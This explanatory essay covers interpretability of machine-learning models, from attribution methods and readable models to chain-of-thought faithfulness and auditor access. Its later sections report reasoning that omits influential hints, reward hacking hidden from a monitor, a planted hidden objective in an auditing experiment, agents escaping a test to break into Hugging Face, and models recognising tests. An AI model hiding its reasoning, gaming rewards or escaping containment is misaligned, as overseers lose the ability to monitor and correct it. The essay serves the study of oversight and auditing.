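Some of this conflict may be harmless. On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradient times input, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. A possible reason, illustrated by the multiplying model, is that a gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change, whereas integrated gradients divide up the output itself, so both can be right about the same case. But this only helps a user who knows what each method measures. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed,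 21 had often run into disagreements. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, one counting a bankruptcy towards the refusal and the other counting it against. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people either settled such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. That would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both misrepresent how the model works.

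Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some widely used methods can't reliably answer the questions people bring to them. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores for a case add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output for the baseline:

Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

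An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would have got on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone, an applicant scores 10, and the baseline average is 4. Completeness requires the method to attribute the whole difference, +6, to income. The applicant may take this to mean that earning more would help. But the +6 depends only on the height of the lender's scoring curve at that income, not on its slope, so it would be the same whether the curve was rising, flat or falling there.

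The theorem extends this to any class of models flexible enough to bend in many places, which includes neural networks of reasonable size. Someone who sees only the scores can't be sure of beating random guessing when predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output depends on that input at all near the case being explained. For example, at (3, 1) with a baseline of (1, 1), the Shapley value of x₂ is zero, but raising x₂ from 1 to 2 doubles the output.

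This is a worst-case result because the rule has to work for every model in the class, and a rule may work better for a particular trained network. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. A bank that wants to know whether a higher income would have changed a decision can enter higher incomes and look at the results. An applicant who can't run the bank's model has to rely on what the bank reports.

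Correlated inputs cause further problems. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring inputs separately can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, while scoring whole groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which has a computer-checked proof, concerns rankings of inputs by importance. If two inputs carry almost the same information, two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A ranking faithful to each model must then put them in opposite orders, so it can't also stay the same when developers retrain the model. The only solution is to leave the two inputs unranked. Krishna and colleagues note that people can also manipulate explanations to make a biased model look fair, which researchers call "fair washing".

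### The reasoning that a language model writes

The most common text explanation today is a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This reasoning is more closely tied to the output than the explanations in Lipton's game example, because the same network produces both, and the text it has written so far is part of the input for the next word, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the network can also use information that it never writes down, and a model may describe adding two numbers by the method taught in school when its network computed the sum differently.

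Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

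The researchers also trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and choosing that answer earned a reward. The models learned to choose it more than 99% of the time, but in most of the set-ups they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. A model could answer these questions without writing much down. On a task too hard to do without written steps, it may have to write out more of the reasoning behind its answer.

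Both models date from early 2025, and later evidence suggests that training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well in training without doing the task as intended. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

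During the run, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grading process could no longer see the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa cite this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

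Lipton warned in 2016 that people who optimise explanations to satisfy subjective demands may end up, "deliberately or not", with plausible but misleading ones. The Google run is a clear example of this happening by accident. The penalty discouraged the model from mentioning the hacks, although nobody had set out to hide them.

Models also differ in how well they can control their written reasoning when asked. The CoTControl benchmark measures this, and Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on it than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist. A high score gives people who monitor a model's reasoning less reason to assume that the text is complete, though it doesn't show that the model hides anything.

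### Useful without being mechanistic

An explanation can be useful even if it shows little about how the model works. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME's explanations highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection, and its accuracy on web pages about the two subjects was only 57.3%. After the researchers removed many of the misleading words and retrained, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the held-out messages but rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

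For this to work, LIME only had to give the researchers a lead, not describe the classifier's mechanism. They could check the lead by removing the words and testing again, so a bad one would have wasted some of their time. An applicant who receives a wrong explanation of a refusal usually has no such check, and may spend a year improving the wrong thing.

Lipton gives two more reasons to defend post-hoc explanations. They let people learn something about an opaque model without replacing it with a less accurate one, and they are the only kind that humans, such as the loan officer, can offer. But Lipton also uses the comparison with humans to warn that these explanations can mislead. Journalists and social scientists have shown that when admissions officers credit successful applicants with "leadership" or "originality", these words often disguise racial or gender discrimination. The stated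 reasons alone could not have revealed this, because they sound the same whether or not the officer discriminated.

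## Should important decisions be left to models simple enough to read?

Because post-hoc explanations can misdescribe a model, some researchers argue that decisions about lives or liberty should rest on models that people can read directly. Their standard example comes from a 1990s study of pneumonia patients.

### The asthma rule

The study was meant to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that neural networks predicted this most accurately. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen patient who died as higher-risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

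The researchers also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule assigned a lower risk of dying to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would withhold the care that had kept their death rate low.

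Nobody showed that the networks had picked up the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks "certainly" had, while Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, says "probably". The researchers knew several ways to correct a network's treatment of asthma, but they were more worried about similar patterns they didn't know about. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could find the weight and change it.

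Testing the networks on held-out records would not have exposed the problem, because those records contained the same pattern. Removing the pattern from the networks might even have lowered their test scores.

### A model made of graphs

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a generalised additive model. Its basic form is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

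Here p is the predicted probability of death, the x's are 46 facts about the patient, and β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk. An additive model can have a curve of any shape for each fact, where logistic regression has a straight line. To follow a prediction, a person looks up the patient's value on each graph and adds the heights.

The average risk of death is about 10%, which corresponds to a total of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If nothing else mattered, an 86-year-old with that fever would have a total of about −0.85, or a 30% risk. A 40-year-old without the fever would get −0.27 for age, which gives a risk of about 8%.

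The full model also has 10 terms that each depend on two facts at once, such as age and cancer. People can view these terms as heat maps. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the additive model achieved most of that improvement.

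The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, and an expert could delete it or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, a pattern the original study had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph showed that the records contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as 0.

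The graphs show what the model does with each fact, but someone with medical knowledge still has to recognise a dangerous pattern. Whether a pattern is dangerous also depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model correct for an insurer, who wants to know how patients will fare under existing care, but not for deciding on treatment.

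An additive model can also be too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues trained a second one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It matched the best black box they tried (an AUC of 0.783 against 0.784), but it had more than 4,000 terms. The paper shows only the six that raised the risk most for each of three patients. In Lipton's terms, such a model may be decomposable, but nobody could simulate it in reasonable time, and a bad graph could go unnoticed among thousands.

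### Rudin's argument

Rudin generalises from cases like this to a position on all high-stakes decisions. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a simpler model that imitates a black box. A perfect imitation could replace the black box, Rudin argues, but one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong about it in one case in ten, and nobody can be sure which.

Even a close imitation may rely on different inputs. Suppose a model predicts arrests using only age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. An imitation could reproduce most of its predictions using race, leading people to conclude wrongly that the original rates someone as high-risk because they are black. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

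This argument holds for explanations that imitate a whole model, but other kinds can be exactly true. Barceló and colleagues studied one such kind, the sufficient reason, which is a set of facts that guarantees the model's answer. But each sufficient reason covers a single decision, so a hospital could collect many of them without learning what else the model would do.

Rudin's second claim is that a readable model is often just as accurate when the data form a table with meaningful columns. The main example is a list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

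1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found this list by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, for example, the program keeps a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On records from Broward County, Florida, the program took less than a minute to find a list that provably minimises this sum. According to Rudin, the list's rates of false alarms and missed arrests are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

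That result is damaging for COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about complex models, because COMPAS is hard to examine more because it is secret than because it is complicated. Rudin also cites more relevant evidence, from studies in which readable methods predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine learning. The rule list also has an obvious flaw, since it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record. But a defence lawyer can see this and object in court.

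The second example is a 2018 credit competition in which FICO required entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as black boxes on the data, and that an additive model Rudin helped build won a prize. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) still describes a trade-off between readability and performance, but it compares logistic regression with combinations of decision trees. Both accounts could be right, because additive models are more flexible than logistic regression.

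### Many equally good models

Rudin offers a reason to expect accurate readable models in many fields. It relies on the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one known:

Rashomon set = { f : error(f) ≤ lowest known error + ε }

where ε is a small tolerance. A limited amount of data can rarely single out one model. Two models that are each right about 900 of 1,000 people may disagree about as many as 200 of them. If the set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably includes a model simple enough to read.

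Rudin presents this as a conjecture. The main evidence is that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same table, which suggests that the set of good models is large. There is less reason to expect a simple model among the best when one kind of model far outperforms the others. Even if a simple one exists, finding it may take a lot of computation.

Large Rashomon sets also make readable models harder to interpret. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can show clearly different curves. The curve for age in one model therefore accurately describes that model, but another model might fit the same patients equally well with a different curve. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. Their choice may also decide whether someone gets a loan, if one model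 would approve it and another would refuse it.

### How much accuracy do readable models give up?

Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods and found large differences between them. For predicting a number, explainable boosting machines, a modern form of the additive model, ranked first and linear models ranked near the bottom. For choosing between two classes, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and most other methods were hard to separate. The comparison included no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using a readable model.

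In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

More recent results are less favourable to readable models. TabArena, a public benchmark, ranks methods on 51 datasets, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes as a selection from 1,053 meant to represent real-world tables. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the ratings of 99 entries, including these:

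| Method | Elo rating | Average cut in error from switching to the best method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained neural network) | 1,957 | 4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained neural network) | 1,859 | 8% |
| CatBoost, tuned (sum of many trees) | 1,389 | 17% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | 1,220 | 21% |
| Random forest, tuned | 1,138 | 23% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 35% |

Elo ratings come from chess and reflect how often one method beats another. On the usual scale, CatBoost's lead means that it beats the boosting machine in about seven comparisons out of ten, and Kumo-Tabular would beat the boosting machine in nearly all of them. The last column shows that the margins can be modest, particularly between CatBoost and the boosting machine.

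The boosting machine is ahead of the tuned random forest, so a readable model can still beat a well-known black box. But the leading entries are now networks pretrained on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. Given labelled examples from a new table, such a network predicts the remaining cases without further training. None of these networks existed when Rudin wrote in 2018, and they weaken the claim that readable models lose little accuracy.

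Averages also hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven datasets, scored on a scale from 0 to 1. On one, logistic regression scored 0.782 and XGBoost, which also adds up many trees, scored 0.815. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost scored 0.974, though a single decision tree reached 0.932.

Additive models do worst when the outcome depends on many facts in combination, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when an odd number of three yes-or-no facts are true. A model whose terms each use only one or two facts can't represent this rule, because its scores for the "yes" cases add up to the same total as its scores for the "no" cases, so the "yes" cases can't all score higher. A linear model can't pick out the cases where exactly one of two facts is true for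 the same reason.

Rudin objects to benchmarks in general because they test every method on a fixed table of data. In practice, analysts who can read a model notice errors in the data, fix them and train again. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and reprocessing the data. An analyst might notice the gap in the heart-rate records this way. Benchmarks also reward any pattern that holds in the test data, including one like the asthma rule.

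### When the readable model is worse

Giving up accuracy can hurt people too. On the pneumonia dataset where the gap was widest, when comparing a patient who died with one who survived, logistic regression rated the survivor as the higher risk 23% of the time, compared with 14% for the network. Choosing logistic regression avoided dangers that nobody could see in the network, but it might also have led hospitals to send home patients whom the network would have identified as high-risk. Caruana and colleagues don't estimate either harm.

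Lipton warns that some arguments against black boxes seem to rule out any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks. For example, winning doctors' trust with transparent models might conflict with the longer-term goal of improving health care. Lipton wants people to check, before they give up predictive power, that they aren't simply conceding to "institutional biases against new methods". In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin call being restricted to readable models "often a severe limitation", but they accept that a less accurate readable model may be preferable where interpretability is paramount.

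Doctors prescribe some drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that patients do better on them. A hospital could justify an opaque model in the same way, but it would need a trial of decisions made with the model. Accuracy on old records shows only how well the model predicts what happened when doctors were making the decisions. The asthma pattern would improve that accuracy, but patients in a trial could die if decisions relied on it. Even a trial that found an average benefit might miss harm to a small group.

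Doctors and judges are opaque too, so a ban on opaque decision-makers would also exclude them. If an opaque model makes fewer harmful mistakes than the doctors it would replace, a hospital that rejects it for being opaque is holding it to a higher standard than the doctors, and patients will suffer more harmful mistakes as a result.

There are some reasons to treat doctors and models differently. The doctors in the pneumonia study knew that asthma was dangerous and acted on it, but the records the model learned from showed only how well their patients did. A faulty model also repeats its mistake in every hospital that uses it, while doctors' mistakes vary more. On the other hand, researchers can test a model on thousands of cases, which would be impractical with a doctor.

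The comparison with humans matters only if the alternative to the black box is a human. A hospital can't choose a doctor whose brain is readable, because there are none. But if it has an additive model as accurate as its neural network, it can use the additive model, and the opacity of doctors is no reason to prefer the network.

Rudin proposed two policies. One would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The other, which is weaker, would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are. Both put the burden of proof on those who want to use a black box, and Rudin had never found a high-stakes problem that needed one. Judging by TabArena, the first rule would now allow many pretrained networks, because no readable model performs as well. Under the second, a court or hospital would still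 learn how much accuracy it was gaining by giving up readability.

Sellers have little reason to volunteer this information. Rudin notes that they profit from secrecy, while a defendant may serve a longer sentence because of a clerk's typing error. If each of the 130 entries on a COMPAS questionnaire had a 1% chance of error, about 73% of questionnaires would contain at least one mistake.

### Images and language

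Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. A single pixel or word means much less on its own. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so an additive model with one term per word would give them the same score. For images and language, no fully readable model has abilities comparable to those of large neural networks.

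Rudin argues that image networks can be made partly readable, and describes one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It might match one patch to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and another to its throat, then add up the weighted similarities to choose a species. Networks of this kind were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. A viewer can see which patches matched and follow the final sum, but the earlier layers, which determine what counts as similar, are as hard to read as before.

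Hidden errors like the asthma rule also occur in models that analyze images. Rudin cites a network for detecting pneumonia that used the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine, not the state of the patient's lungs.

Hospitals could use one model to identify findings in X-rays and a second, readable model to estimate risk from them. The pneumonia records that Caruana and colleagues used already included chest X-ray findings, such as a collapsed lung, and the additive model combined them with facts such as age and temperature. If an image network supplied those findings, nobody could read the network, but a doctor could check each finding against the X-ray and see how much it added to the patient's predicted risk.

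## Who is looking, and what can each of them inspect?

A doctor can check a network's finding against an X-ray, but most patients would learn nothing from the same image. Lipton's definitions of transparency require that "a person" can understand the model, but don't specify which person. Philosophers and computer scientists have since tried to include the observer in the definition.

### Opaque to whom?

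The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations in science, called a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't then know everything about it that matters. The invented lender's linear model is therefore transparent to the analyst who fitted it and opaque to an applicant who has never seen it. Showing the applicant the formula and explaining it would remove that opacity. Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to someone who could never know everything that matters about it, given the kind of being they are. Nobody could read the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro in a lifetime, whatever their training or permissions.

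Which facts about a model matter depends on what the person wants to know. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) treats opacity as relative to an agent, and concludes that it may be better to speak of "many Black Box Problems" than of one. It sorts people's questions using three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system does and why, what procedure it follows, and which physical parts carry out the procedure. A refused applicant mostly asks the first kind of question, such as what the model took into account and how that relates to repaying a loan. An engineer fixing a fault needs to know the procedure, so an answer that satisfies the applicant may not help the engineer.

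Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that people use "opacity" sometimes for a property of an AI system and sometimes for the situation of the humans who deal with it. Engineers have to build a different system to fix the first kind, while teaching or disclosure may be enough to fix the second. Both descriptions are partly right for a large network, because its size is a property of the network but is an obstacle only because humans read slowly and remember little.

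*How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) offers a more practical division, looking at systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. It separates deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that comes from the scale and character of machine learning itself. The first is a lack of access and the second a lack of skill, but the third remains even when an expert has full access. Some of that third kind is due to a lack of science, which further research might remedy, and some may be essential in Humphreys's sense.

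*Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) argues that the best way to make a system transparent depends on where its opacity comes from. Publication would help with COMPAS, for example, but Kimi's weights are already public, so its remaining opacity has another source.

Even a skilled observer with full access has to choose whether to examine the algorithm as a whole, the code that carries it out, or a particular run of that code on particular hardware and data. A lawyer who knew the COMPAS formula could still miss a clerk's typing error, because the error is in the run, not the formula. Similarly, a description of a chatbot's model isn't enough to establish what happened in one conversation, because the company may have switched to a new version or put its own instructions ahead of the user's message.

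### Roles around a system

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, list six roles that people can have in relation to a machine-learning system, and consider what would help each of them. They use "transparency" for how much information a system provides about its workings and training data, which is closer to disclosure than to Lipton's meaning. The table gives their views in other words, for a loan decision:

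| Role | In a loan decision | Explanations of outputs | Information about workings and training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creators | The engineers, and the firm that owns the system | Important | Important |
| Operators | Staff who enter the applicant's details | Important | Only if they need it to ask good questions |
| Executors | Senior staff who decide how to use the result | Important | Little use, unless they also operate the system |
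| Decision-subjects | The applicant | Important | Important in some cases |
| Data-subjects | Past applicants whose records trained the model | No use, as they never see the outputs | Important |
| Examiners | A regulator or ombudsman | Important | Important |

Data-subjects rarely appear in discussions of black boxes, and many don't know they are data-subjects. If a past applicant asks the lender to delete their record, the effect depends on the model. A nearest-neighbour model uses its stored cases directly, so its behaviour may change at once, but a neural network's weights stay the same until someone retrains it. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that people may want to know this before they ask for deletion.

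Examiners, unlike the other roles, need to be able to run past versions of a model. An investigator who wants to know why a system refused someone last year has to run it as it was then, which is difficult if the owner keeps updating the model. The investigator may also want to change one detail and see whether the old version would have decided differently.

These interests can conflict. An applicant who understands the model can try to lower their risk score, so the lender has a reason to keep them from understanding it. One person can also have several roles. A driver with a route-planning app operates it, decides whether to follow its advice and lives with the result. When a doctor uses a diagnostic system, Tomsett and colleagues list both the doctor and the patient as executors. They call this debatable because the doctor recommends a treatment and the patient accepts or refuses it.

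*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) objects that lists of roles mix up what people know with what they need. Some lists put doctors and patients together as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, although the two groups need different explanations. An auditor may want as much detail as an engineer while knowing less about machine learning. People in almost every role want to know whether a model is biased.

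They also divide knowledge by type and by what it concerns, rejecting the usual alternative of a single scale from novice to expert. Knowledge can be formal (what textbooks teach), instrumental (how to use the tools) or personal (what someone has learned from experience). Each type can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider setting, such as a courthouse or a city with a history of discrimination in lending. That gives nine combinations, and a person can be strong in some and weak in others.

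Calling a refused loan applicant or their neighbour a novice would overlook the knowledge that matters most here. The applicant may know no statistics but remember that one of the late payments on file was the bank's own mistake, which no engineer could learn from the model's weights. A neighbour who knows how banks once refused loans to whole districts might recognise that a postcode in the model stands in for race.

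Suresh and colleagues applied their categories to 58 papers on interpretability and found that the categories could consistently describe the people in those papers. This is evidence that the categories are flexible enough, but not that explanations designed with them work any better. Suresh and colleagues also point out that many interpretability methods don't name an intended user, and that those methods tend to be easiest to understand for the people who build them. They add that many organisations say they want to give users insight into their systems, but only the organisations' own developers end up using the methods.

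### Seven views of a language model

A large language model offers more to inspect than a loan formula does. Besides the final answer, it may produce written reasoning, though some products show only a summary of it. Developers publish documentation, such as reports of safety tests. The model also assigns a probability to every possible next token before software picks one, and these probabilities show how close it came to writing something else. Other things to inspect are the weights, the activations they produce for a given input, and the training data.

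The table shows what seven kinds of people can usually inspect in late 2026. The first four rows apply to closed models, which their developers run on their own machines. Terms differ between developers and change often.

| Who | Outputs | Summarised reasoning | Raw reasoning | Documentation | Output probabilities | Weights and activations | Training data | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
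| Affected person | What the decision-maker passes on | No | No | Public, if they know which model | No | No | No | Access |
| Lay user | Own conversations | Often | Rarely | Public | Rarely | No | No | Skill |
| Professional user | Own cases | If the product shows it | Rarely | Public, plus the seller's | Rarely | No | No | Access, then skill |
| Application developer | Any test they pay for | Often | Rarely | Public | From some services | No | No | Access |
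| Outside researcher with open weights | Any test they can run | Not needed | Yes | Public | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Science |
| Appointed assessor | Yes, sometimes for unreleased models | Not needed | By agreement | Some internal | By agreement | By agreement | Selected parts | Access |
| The lab's own staff | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if their work requires it | Yes, if their work requires it | Science |

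The last column lists the obstacle whose removal would help each person most. Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applications. A rejected applicant may not know that a model was involved, let alone which one. If the employer told them, they could, without special training, read the model's public documentation or give the same model their application with one detail changed.

Anyone can download Kimi's weights, but a person without training in machine learning would learn nothing from them. They can still learn a good deal from the model's outputs, for example by asking a question twice in different words and comparing the answers.

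A doctor who uses a diagnostic product built on a language model may see less of the model than someone chatting with it at home, because the seller decides what to display. The doctor can check the answer against the patient, which most lay users couldn't do. The doctor mainly lacks evidence of how the product performs on patients like their own, which the seller could supply. Reading the weights would require skills few doctors have.

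An application developer, who builds products on someone else's model, can send it the same request a thousand times, changing one fact at a time. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test in place of attribution scores. But the developer can't see inside the model. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, accepts that a language model is a black box to anyone who can only send it text and read its replies, but calls this "a limit of access, not of the technology". Henry, an amateur who experiments on language models at home, argues that someone who has the weights can read a model's internal state layer by layer.

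An outside researcher with open weights can record every activation, switch parts of the network off and train it further. Researchers who can't afford a cluster have to study smaller models, because the largest ones don't fit in an ordinary computer's memory. At one byte per parameter, Kimi's weights would take up 2.8 terabytes. Developers usually don't publish the training data, although a few do, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models. Even with both the weights and the data, a researcher would face the same scientific problem as the lab's staff, which is how to work out from the numbers what the network is doing.

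### What more access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for deeper access and distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and uses the system, including its code, training data and internal test results.

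With only black-box access, an auditor has to guess which inputs might make a model give dangerous instructions. With gradients, software can calculate which changes to an input make those instructions more likely. With the weights, the auditor can also train the model a little further, which may reveal abilities it doesn't normally display. Outside-the-box access helps the auditor decide where to look. Casper, Ezell and colleagues conclude that auditors should always state what access they had, because finding no problems means less when they could inspect little.

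*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden aim and asked teams to find it. They first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that this training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing well with whatever scored it.

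Four teams that knew nothing about this training had up to three days to investigate. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

Four teams are too few for firm conclusions, and the design makes it hard to tell which kind of access mattered. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, which the fourth lacked, and the training data contained documents that explicitly described the flaws. A team could in principle have found these with a text search, without examining the model's activations. The experiment is good evidence that weights and data together work better than queries alone, but it doesn't show much about what someone could find in an open-weight model without its training data. An objective that researchers planted may also be easier to find than an unintended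 one, because some record of it exists.

Anthropic later built AI agents to play the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that combining findings from many parallel runs raised this to 42%.

The timing of an auditor's access can matter as much as its extent. Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release, although OpenAI says that it has supported independent tests of earlier versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version is not enough. It cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The behaviour arose much earlier in development,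 so nobody could have caught it by testing a finished model. Apollo also says that some dangers depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and that models may recognise when they are being tested.

Access to documents can also change a conclusion. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of 2. It gave a private version of the same report to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement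 was consistent with that figure, but readers were unlikely to guess it from the statement alone.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR, which had seen the private report and much other unpublished data, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

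### Assessors inside the labs

METR had reached this kind of access in stages. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". The stated aim was to close the gap between what evaluators and the company itself understand about a company's systems. Anthropic says it can't tell the public everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive.

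Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require them to remove information in categories the two sides defined in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls into each category.

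Evaluators with high access may be unable to share the evidence they see with outside readers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first major assessment of Anthropic under high access, says that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence, and it lists the important items it could and couldn't discuss, though some were hard to describe without revealing them.

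So the public has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, though it at least knows how much. More access would not have resolved the uncertainty about what the redacted evidence meant. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems. They may also talk to the staff responsible.

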